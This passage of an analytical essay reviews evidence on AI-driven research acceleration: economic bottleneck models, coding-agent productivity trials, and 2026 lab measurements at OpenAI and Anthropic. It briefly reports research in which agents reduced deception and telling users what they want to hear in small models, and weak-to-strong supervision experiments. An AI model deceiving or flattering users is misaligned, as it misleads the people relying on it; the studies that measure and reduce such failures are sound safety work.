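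He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent. He defined this as effective training compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. So even someone who finds the argument from compute unconvincing can think an explosion on this scale probably won't happen.

### Data and other slow steps

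Training AI takes data as well as compute, and people can't write text or demonstrate skills a thousand times faster. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from automatically checked answers instead, but it is unclear how far this method will extend to fields such as biology.

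Forethought divides the problem into quantity, quality and coverage:

- **Quantity** means more data of a kind that developers already have. Forethought does not expect this to stop a software explosion, because better algorithms need less data and researchers can use the same data in every experiment.
- **Quality** means better examples of the same skill. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose. Once AI surpasses the best experts, nobody can supply better demonstrations, so AI will have to produce them by thinking for longer or inventing harder exercises.
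- **Coverage** means data about skills that are missing altogether. Today's AI understands the transformer partly because people have written about it so often. If AI invented a successor, there would be no textbooks or old code from which the next model could learn it.

Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion, probably by no more than a factor of two, but not to stop it from accelerating, because the lack of human examples would make every round of improvement harder by about the same proportion. If each round takes three-quarters as long as the one before, making every round 50 percent longer doesn't change that ratio.

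That is correct as long as the handicap stays constant. If it grew by a third with every round, it would cancel the acceleration. Better training examples could well become harder to make as AI moves further beyond human ability, and Forethought has no measurements that rule this out. Its case also depends on AI learning more from each example. People already do, so this is possible, but Forethought admits that it is unclear how much language models have improved at it. Forethought also considers data a plausible obstacle to automating AI research in the first place, because there are far fewer records of good research taste than of good code.

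A slow step can also be part of the AI system itself. Suppose running a model takes two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Cunningham and colleagues show that the other process soon accounts for almost all of the total cost, so progress stalls after a "growth spurt". For example, if a piece of low-level code already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, no improvement to that code can more than double its speed.

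Some research tasks may also still need people. If AI did 95 percent of the work with unlimited speed and people did the rest, Amdahl's law would allow a 20-fold gain. With σ at 0.3, the gain would be only 3.6-fold. Either limit disappears if AI also takes over the last 5 percent. Chan and colleagues say there are no good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also treats research tasks as complements, but leaves a full account of compute to later work.

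### Weak links in the whole economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same formula to the whole economy, which needs far more kinds of work than a laboratory. A long list of tasks takes the place of compute and labour. People or machines can do each task, and companies switch to machines when machines become cheaper than people. A task that stays slow is a "weak link" that limits total output, however fast the other tasks become.

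They set σ at 0.3, the average elasticity between labour and capital in a review of many studies, though some recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. In their model these figures are upper limits for σ, because companies can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. They also note that computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. The share fell because the price of computers dropped faster than their use grew, as one would expect if computers are complements to other inputs.

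In Jones and Tonetti's most striking example, machines do all the tasks of the software industry with infinite productivity. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. GDP would rise by about 2 percent with σ at 0.5, and by less than 1 percent with σ at 0.3. If machines did the same for half of everything that workers do, which amounts to a third of GDP, the gain would still be less than 20 percent.

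These caps follow the same formula as those in the first table. Output can't exceed α^(1/ρ), where α is now the share of the economy that stays the same. These caps are just as sensitive to σ. With σ at 0.75 instead of 0.3, automating a third of the economy would make GDP 3.4 times as large.

The examples also assume that nothing else changes. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, higher output funds more research, research improves the machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate this loop at two speeds, one based on American business since 1950 and the other on the computer industry since 1987.

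| | Whole economy follows past business trends | Whole economy follows the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly productivity growth of machines on a task, beyond that of people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Economic growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Result if machines can eventually do everything | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 |

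In the slower simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be on the existing trend. Jones and Tonetti also try a version in which people must always do 3 percent of the tasks. Growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. In the slower simulation, this version looks the same as full automation for the next 75 years, so people could not tell from economic statistics in time which future to expect.

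In this model, tasks that still need people hold back the rest, but growth can explode once machines take over the last of them.

### How solid are these forecasts?

The simulations depend on estimates of how many tasks machines have already taken over. Jones and Tonetti got these from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they asked to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each task had been in past decades. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation in American business was half the tool's estimate, the smallest yearly advantage of machines over people that fits their data falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

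*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) accepts the model as an account of the past but questions its use for forecasting. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back. The essay also suggests that AI could make research more productive, so the past values in the equation for new ideas may no longer hold.

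The objection about the direction of research is strong. A weak link becomes more valuable as everything around it speeds up, so people will try harder to remove it. But they may fail, because tasks that have resisted automation for decades may be difficult rather than neglected. The essay also proposes adding "digital workers" to the model as a separate input. This would change less than it seems, because the model already lets machines replace people at any task. What matters is how many tasks AI can take over in a short time, and a model based on the years since 1950 can't predict that.

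### A fast laboratory in a slow economy

Of the essay's objections to Jones and Tonetti's model, the most important for an intelligence explosion is that it has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Research in the model uses the same mix of goods as everything else, so every weak link in the economy also holds back research. Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten classroom. An AI laboratory doesn't have to automate either to find a better algorithm. Slow growth in their simulations is therefore good evidence about living standards but weak evidence about the pace of AI research.

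Cunningham and colleagues build this difference into their model by separating narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. The narrow abilities can accelerate while the economy changes little. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, since results in programming and mathematics are easy to check. If AI research consisted mostly of software tasks, infinite software might transform AI while adding only 2 percent to GDP.

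The two kinds of bottleneck are partly connected. Companies need revenue or investors to pay for more chips, and data centres need electricity and local consent. Cunningham and colleagues report that opposition from residents led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An intelligence explosion that depended on more hardware would run into these limits, while one driven by software alone could get further before reaching them.

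Forethought thinks the wider economy would follow quickly, and guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. The one-year estimate assumes that AI can by then learn as efficiently as people do and that companies agree to share their data. It also concerns learning how to do the work, which is only part of automating a weak link. To rewire a building, AI would also need a robot body, which someone has to manufacture.

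Weak links delay the benefits of AI, but they don't protect society from harm in the same way. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to one link can do great harm when the whole chain depends on it. Better software alone may do little for GDP, but someone could use an AI that excels at programming to break into the financial system, even if no other part of the economy had progressed.

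## Has AI broken Brooks's limit on software productivity?

Programmers began using AI earlier and more heavily than most other workers, so their output is a good place to look for slow steps that hold back the rest of the work. It is also a test of Brooks's prediction that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

### What would count as a silver bullet?

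Brooks's forecast covered the decade ending in 1996, so applying it to AI requires a new start date. One candidate is June 2022, when GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely used coding assistant based on a language model. Counting from then, AI would have to raise productivity tenfold by 2032 to qualify as a silver bullet. At a constant growth rate, productivity would reach about 2.5 times its starting level after four years.

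The gain would have to be in finished, reliable software per person. Lines of code are a poor measure, because AI often writes more of them than a job needs. Speed on selected tasks can mislead too. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that AI made assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster for seven of METR's technical staff. According to the analysis, these figures are a soft upper limit and the true gain in productivity is substantially lower, so even the top figure doesn't show that AI is a silver bullet. People use AI most where it helps most, and sometimes on work they would otherwise have skipped.

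AI could also exceed a lower limit. If accidental work is "about half" of the total, as Brooks estimated, tools that speed up only that work can at most double productivity. A fourfold gain would not be a silver bullet, but it would show either that accidental work made up more than half of the total or that AI had begun to do essential work.

### What the controlled trials found

The best-known early figure comes from GitHub's own researchers, who asked 95 developers to build a simple web server. Those with Copilot, which at the time only suggested code as they typed, finished about 55 percent faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, notes that the result of this one two-hour exercise became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers.

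A much larger set of experiments covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company. Developers randomly given an AI assistant for their ordinary work completed 26 percent more tasks on average. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) notes that results varied considerably between the experiments. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers gained most, while senior developers who knew their code well had little or no measurable gain. This fits Brooks's picture of a tool that removes accidental work, since beginners presumably lose more time to unfamiliar languages and libraries.

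Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested more capable tools on harder work. Their 16 developers had spent an average of five years on the projects involved. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. Between February and June 2025, most developers chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

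This small trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general. METR (2025), which ran it, regarded people's poor judgment of their own speed-up as a much more robust finding than the slowdown. Their misjudgment is a reason to be careful with surveys in which programmers report large gains.

A second trial began in August 2025, when developers were switching to agents that can edit files and run tests by themselves. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the newcomers took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more), so neither result rules out no effect.

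METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, at least for $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it, so the trial missed those tenfold gains. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

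*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing tasks and people. Its assumptions were chosen to favour a high figure, and they raised the estimated overall speed-up from about 6 percent to 20 percent, still far short of tenfold. But nobody can tell from the data how many twenty-hour jobs developers withheld from the experiment, and agents have improved greatly since.

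### From code to finished software

Company records cover newer agents and far more people, but without random assignment. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026. They counted merged pull requests, which are sets of changes accepted into a project's main code. By April, the engineers had merged 24 percent more than forecast from colleagues who used neither tool, with an interval of 14.5 to 33.7 percent.

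The gain showed no clear sign of fading over the four months. It came on top of any benefit from the AI tools that Microsoft engineers already had, so it understates the total effect of AI. But the keenest engineers may have been about to produce more anyway, and a pull request can be large or trivial. The researchers acknowledge that they work for a company that sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gains through to released software. They used data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier. The table shows output as a multiple of what it would have been without AI.

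| Output | With autocomplete only | With agents as well |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3× | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 1.5× | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4× | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 1.1× | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.1× | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.1× | 1.3× |

Pull requests have grown fast enough to reach a tenfold gain by 2032, but releases have fallen far behind that pace. The figure for releases excludes agents that work entirely on their own, because Demirer and colleagues could not isolate those agents' contribution. It would also miss any increase in how much each release contains. But releases are a much better measure of finished software than lines of code, which rose 17-fold, because some of the added code may be padding.

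To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues applied the same formula that economists use for compute and research labour, with the previous stage's output and human effort as the two inputs. The best fit to the autocomplete data gave an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 for the previous stage's output. At these values, even unlimited free code would raise the number of finished files by only 59 percent. The gain shrinks at each later stage, to 32 percent for commits, 20 percent for pull requests, 14 percent for projects and 9 percent for releases. Agents that work alongside a developer raised releases by 20 percent, about twice the model's limit for faster coding alone. If the model is roughly right, these agents must also be helping with later stages. But Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized, and the 20 percent depends heavily on Claude Code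 users, whose releases rose by 29 percent. Users of the other two agents showed almost no increase.

The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps attracted no more use in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to use more apps. Only the first explanation would be evidence against AI's ability to produce good software. The results might also differ for business software, which app stores mostly leave out.

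*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses company records from 718 firms, up to March 2026, to compare early adopters of agents with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms introduced agents, their engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests. But the number of work items they completed and put into use did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The items didn't seem to get bigger either, judging by a statistical model's estimates of how long each would take.

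This is the strongest evidence that AI had not yet been a silver bullet for ordinary companies. The averages include engineers who seldom used the agents, so regular users may have gained more. But including them can't explain why code grew faster than finished work, because the same engineers produced both.

Workers report larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers in early 2026. The median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question about value. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The participants were mostly people whom METR could easily reach, and only about 2 percent of those it emailed replied, so even the medians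 may be too high.

### Is the software as good?

Brooks's standard also includes reliability, for which there is less evidence. The *Vibe Coding* review cites the 2024 DORA report, a large survey of developers, in which organizations were already delivering software more slowly and less stably while most people expected AI to raise individual productivity. The survey was done before agents were common, and it can't show that AI was the cause.

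More recent evidence is mixed. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 developers before and after they began working with agents. Afterward, the developers tested their code somewhat more and wrote descriptions of their changes that were 77 percent longer, although agents may have drafted many of those descriptions. At the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of changes after the firms began using agents. This suggests that reviewers were receiving worse code, but also that they caught some of the problems.

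AI's effect on maintenance takes longer to judge. Murphy-Hill and colleagues warn that their count of pull requests may miss drawbacks such as added complexity, and four months of data are too few to reveal a slow decline. A program that costs half as much to build but twice as much to change could cost more over ten years. This gap in the evidence is serious because, as Brooks pointed out, successful software has to keep changing.

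### Where does the human time go?

Much of the time saved on writing code seems to go into checking it. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer and involved more comments after firms adopted agents. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news report on a study with the same conclusion, reports a 49 percent increase in review times. The technology chief of one AI company told LeadDev that reviewing was now about half a developer's job, and that a project that once had three or four open pull requests at a time now had more than twenty.

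Some projects have responded by limiting contributions. *The Final Bottleneck*, a programmer's essay, describes one that automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. Other projects may check contributions less. Awan found that reviews in public projects had become faster, less detailed and more permissive, but this also happened in projects without agents, so agents probably weren't the main reason.

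Reviewing involves both essential and accidental tasks. Deciding whether a new payroll feature treats night workers correctly is essential, but looking for a mistake the AI made while writing the feature is accidental, because a better AI would not have made it. Longer reviews could therefore mean either that work has shifted from accidental to essential tasks or that AI has created new accidental tasks.

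The late stages of software development have contained plenty of avoidable work before. In *Against essential and accidental complexity*, Luu recalls that the 1,400 developers of Windows 2000 could together merge at most about 100 changes on a good day, because their tools handled parallel work badly. Better tools removed most of that delay, and they might also shorten the present queue for review.

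Direct measurements of how programmers divide their time would help. METR asked about this in its survey but did not have the capacity to analyse the answers. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25 to 35 percent of the work in software development. By Amdahl's law, even if writing code took no time, output would then rise by only a third to a half, which is close to the increase in releases on GitHub. The match may be a coincidence, since agents also help with other stages.

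### Is AI taking over essential work?

In 1986 Brooks counted choosing data structures and algorithms as part of a program's essence. An AI agent that builds a feature from a short description makes many of those choices itself, and also decides which files to change and how new functions should call old ones. So by Brooks's original definition, AI already does some essential work in ordinary software.

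Programmers at Microsoft described to Murphy-Hill and colleagues uses of AI that go beyond typing code faster. One used an agent to split a huge test project into five files, which would previously have been too much work to be worth attempting. Others made prototypes much faster, and Brooks had proposed prototyping as one way to reduce essential work. AI can therefore speed up specification without being given the client's requirements, because the client can reject five versions in a week instead of one.

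People still did much of the work of specifying what they wanted and judging the results. One senior engineer reported that a coding assignment often needed 5 to 10 prompts to clarify what was wanted, and several more to report errors. Another thought the tools suited experienced developers, who can divide work into pieces and check the results for "correctness, completeness, and sanity". Both had attended an internal event about the tools, so they aren't a representative sample, but their remarks do show which work people still had to do.

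Poor understanding of existing code may limit both agents and programmers. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents running models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and concludes that this is the agents' main difficulty. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) concludes that agents raise programmers' productivity but harm their understanding. If so, giving agents more of the coding could leave people less able to do the reviewing that is still their job.

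### Limit broken or limit relocated?

On one reading, AI has only moved the limit. Writing code takes almost no effort, and people spend their time deciding what to build, designing it and judging the result. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* states this view in its title. Brooks's division between accidental and essential work would then hold even if his estimate of "about half" were badly wrong. If AI removed all the accidental work and output per person rose fourfold, he would have underestimated the accidental share, but essential work would still explain why output rose no further.

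*Agentic Software* (2026) extends Brooks's point about interacting parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, each of which may or may not interact, so there are about 35 trillion possible patterns of interaction, while people's ability to reason about them stays roughly constant. This count exaggerates the problem, because modules let designers ignore most of the patterns. Constant human ability also limits progress only while people have to do the reasoning.

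AI may instead be breaking the limit one stage at a time. Demirer and colleagues observe that autocomplete helped only with writing code, while later agents also prepare whole pull requests. They think the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes over more stages. In their model, the cap on output disappears only when no stage needs a person.

If the limit has only moved, better models will keep producing more code while finished software per person levels off, and good designers and reviewers will become more valuable. If the limit is breaking, releases and completed work should start to catch up with code, and people should spend less time on review even as the amount of code grows. The evidence up to spring 2026 better fits a limit that has moved, mainly because finished work at the 718 firms rose so little. But those data predate the strongest current agents, and companies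 often need time to reorganize around a new tool.

Supporters of the first reading also have to avoid making it true by definition. If "essential" comes to mean whatever people still do, no advance in AI could count against Brooks. A fairer test is to keep his original list of tasks and ask how many hours people spend on them.

A tenfold gain means that a job that once took a programmer 40 hours takes 4, including the time spent explaining it, answering questions, checking the result and repairing it later. The senior engineer at Microsoft waited 10 to 15 minutes after each prompt, so ten clarifications could take up to two and a half hours. But the engineer did other work during the waits, and writing the prompts may have taken only minutes, which would leave most of the 4 hours for review and repairs. Companies could find out whether that is enough by recording the hours people spend on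 each finished feature, including fixes over the following year.

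## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI laboratories could gain more from coding agents than the ordinary companies where code grew much faster than finished work. Laboratory staff can use new models before the public does, and computers can check many of their results. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of their research AI does. In November, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving.

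### What the laboratories measured

OpenAI estimated how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results of OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026):

| Time the task would take a person | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
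|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If the tasks were split evenly between monitoring and serving code, agents would finish 52 percent of them at the success rates above. If researchers then made monitoring 80 percent of what they delegate, agents would finish 68 percent without having improved.

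The amount of agent work has grown even faster. In mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By October, they averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in August. But running time and spending are inputs to research, so an agent that works for eight hours on a mistaken approach still adds a full workday to the total.

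A less precise but possibly more informative sign of progress at OpenAI is that attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours where several teams helped colleagues fix broken experiments. One team stopped holding them to concentrate on other improvements. Staff report that agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting.

Anthropic's figures mostly measure output. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain and the fourfold estimate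 is somewhat too high.

In one of Anthropic's examples, from April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic lists it among the jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, so the company did not save four years of anyone's time.

In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Favaro and Wright (2026) divided research and development into 378 categories of work and rated how far AI had automated each one. By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

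The catalogue weights tasks by the human working time they take, so automating 50 five-minute chores counts for much less than automating one week-long project. This makes it a better guide than a count of lines of code or tasks, although Claude produced some of the ratings. If the 26 percent of work that Claude led took people no time, and everything else took as long as before, staff would be only 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead.

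### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

None of these figures shows how much faster AI itself is improving. The table compares four quantities that news reports often treat as the same thing.

| Quantity | A recent figure | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Over 80% at Anthropic | The code may be padded or hardly worth writing |
| Share of delegated tasks completed | 46% at OpenAI, for tasks of 2 to 4 hours | Researchers may choose tasks that suit the agents |
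| Researcher speed-up | About 4× at Anthropic, by the staff's own estimate | People misjudge their own speed, and faster researchers may have to wait for experiments |
| Pace of capability gains | 1.9× the earlier rate at Anthropic | More compute or a new human idea can also raise it |

In July 2026, a researcher at METR suggested three reasons why the volume of code might exaggerate the speed-up. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to write the same function. It may also make people over 20 times faster at writing low-stakes code that is 5 to 20 percent as valuable as ordinary code. Some researchers may also be producing code that doesn't help their research because they enjoy working with AI.

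Even an accurate measurement of researchers' speed would not show how fast AI is improving. Suppose that AI now writes 90 percent of the code at an imaginary laboratory, and that a typical researcher needs the following hours for what used to be a week's work:

| Work | Hours before AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | 14 | 2 |
| Starting and monitoring experiments | 6 | 2 |
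| Choosing questions and designing experiments | 10 | 10 |
| Interpreting results and checking code | 10 | 12 |
| **Total** | **40** | **26** |

The researcher is 1.54 times as fast. But research also needs compute for experiments, and the laboratory has no more of it than before. If we combine labour and compute using the formula with equal weights and ρ = −0.2, research as a whole is only 1.24 times as fast.

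Better algorithms are also only one source of better models. Suppose that half of the gains in capability come from training on more compute, and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Overall progress would then be 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.24 = 1.12 times as fast as before, so models would improve only 12 percent faster even though AI writes nine-tenths of the code.

A real laboratory might gain much more. If researchers became four times as fast, the same steps would make research 1.9 times as fast and overall progress 1.45 times as fast. But compute seems to be scarce. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power assigned to them fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers used the equivalent of about 85 percent of the freed capacity for other models, which suggests they had many other experiments waiting.

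### How fast would researchers have to be?

Estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress vary widely. The METR researcher guessed about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times, and suggests that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. Anthropic wrote that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the speed-up it observed, which would be a speed-up of about 40 times if the staff's fourfold estimate is right.

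Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as progress. The METR researcher left out gains from more compute. In the imaginary laboratory, researchers would have to become about 4.5 times as fast to double the pace of research, but about 12 times as fast to double the pace at which models improve. Even so, 40 looks too high unless compute limits progress much more than it does in the example.

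The staff's estimate may be wrong too. METR criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, imprecise questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. Programmers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

OpenAI asked people how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, which may be an easier question to answer. The median answer from 101 respondents was 40 percent. If the remaining 60 percent could do as much with the agents as the whole team could without them, each person would be about 1.7 times as productive, which is well below fourfold. But the two surveys covered different companies and models, and a team could give up its least productive members first, in which case the true figure would be lower. Some respondents may also have assumed that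 they could still use weaker agents, since the question was only about frontier ones.

### Has progress at Anthropic sped up?

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

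METR based this on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI. Since October 2025, scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than other companies do.

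A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of the four measures it studied, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. People came up with reasoning models, so one good human idea can double the pace.

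*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

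That is a much larger effect than in the worked example, and it is the strongest sign so far that AI is substantially speeding up its own development. But the 80 percent is a judgement, and outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

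Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the company's public report in August described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company thought the overall factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters if a company has promised to act at a threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July.

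A single doubling of the pace is not an intelligence explosion. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a year of data can't show whether AI raised the pace to a new steady rate or started a continuing rise.

### Execution and judgement

AI's gains in research have been largest where someone else has already set the goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs will become 52 times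 as fast.

Claude has also done whole research projects. In one, agents studied whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when it learned from correct answers, then scored the agents by how much of that gap they closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of it in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

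Agents have since done similar work on a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence that AI can invent methods as well as carry them out. But the agents had a score for each failure, so they could try many ideas and keep whatever worked.

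Choosing between ideas before anyone has tested them is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for random guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

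These newer models were far better than their predecessors at tasks such as breaking into computer networks, so greater ability elsewhere did not automatically bring better judgement of proposals. But 92 pairs is a small sample. Chance can move a score up or down by about 10 points, so even the 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50 does not show that a model judges proposals worse than chance. The test also measures agreement with experts, not which proposals would have succeeded, so a model that noticed a flaw the experts had missed would lose a point.

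Anthropic found more encouraging results in a test of smaller decisions. It chose 129 points in real research sessions where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

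Anthropic had picked moments at which the person had made a poor choice, so a model could win without especially good judgement. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64 percent of the time on the first kind and 20 percent on the second would win about 42 percent of the time overall. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is still evidence of improvement on the first kind, though Claude was the judge.

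### Is research taste the essential part?

Brooks believed that the hard part of software was deciding what a program should do, and these results suggest a similar division in AI research. Agents are good at running experiments, but people still make most of the choices. In OpenAI's September report, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

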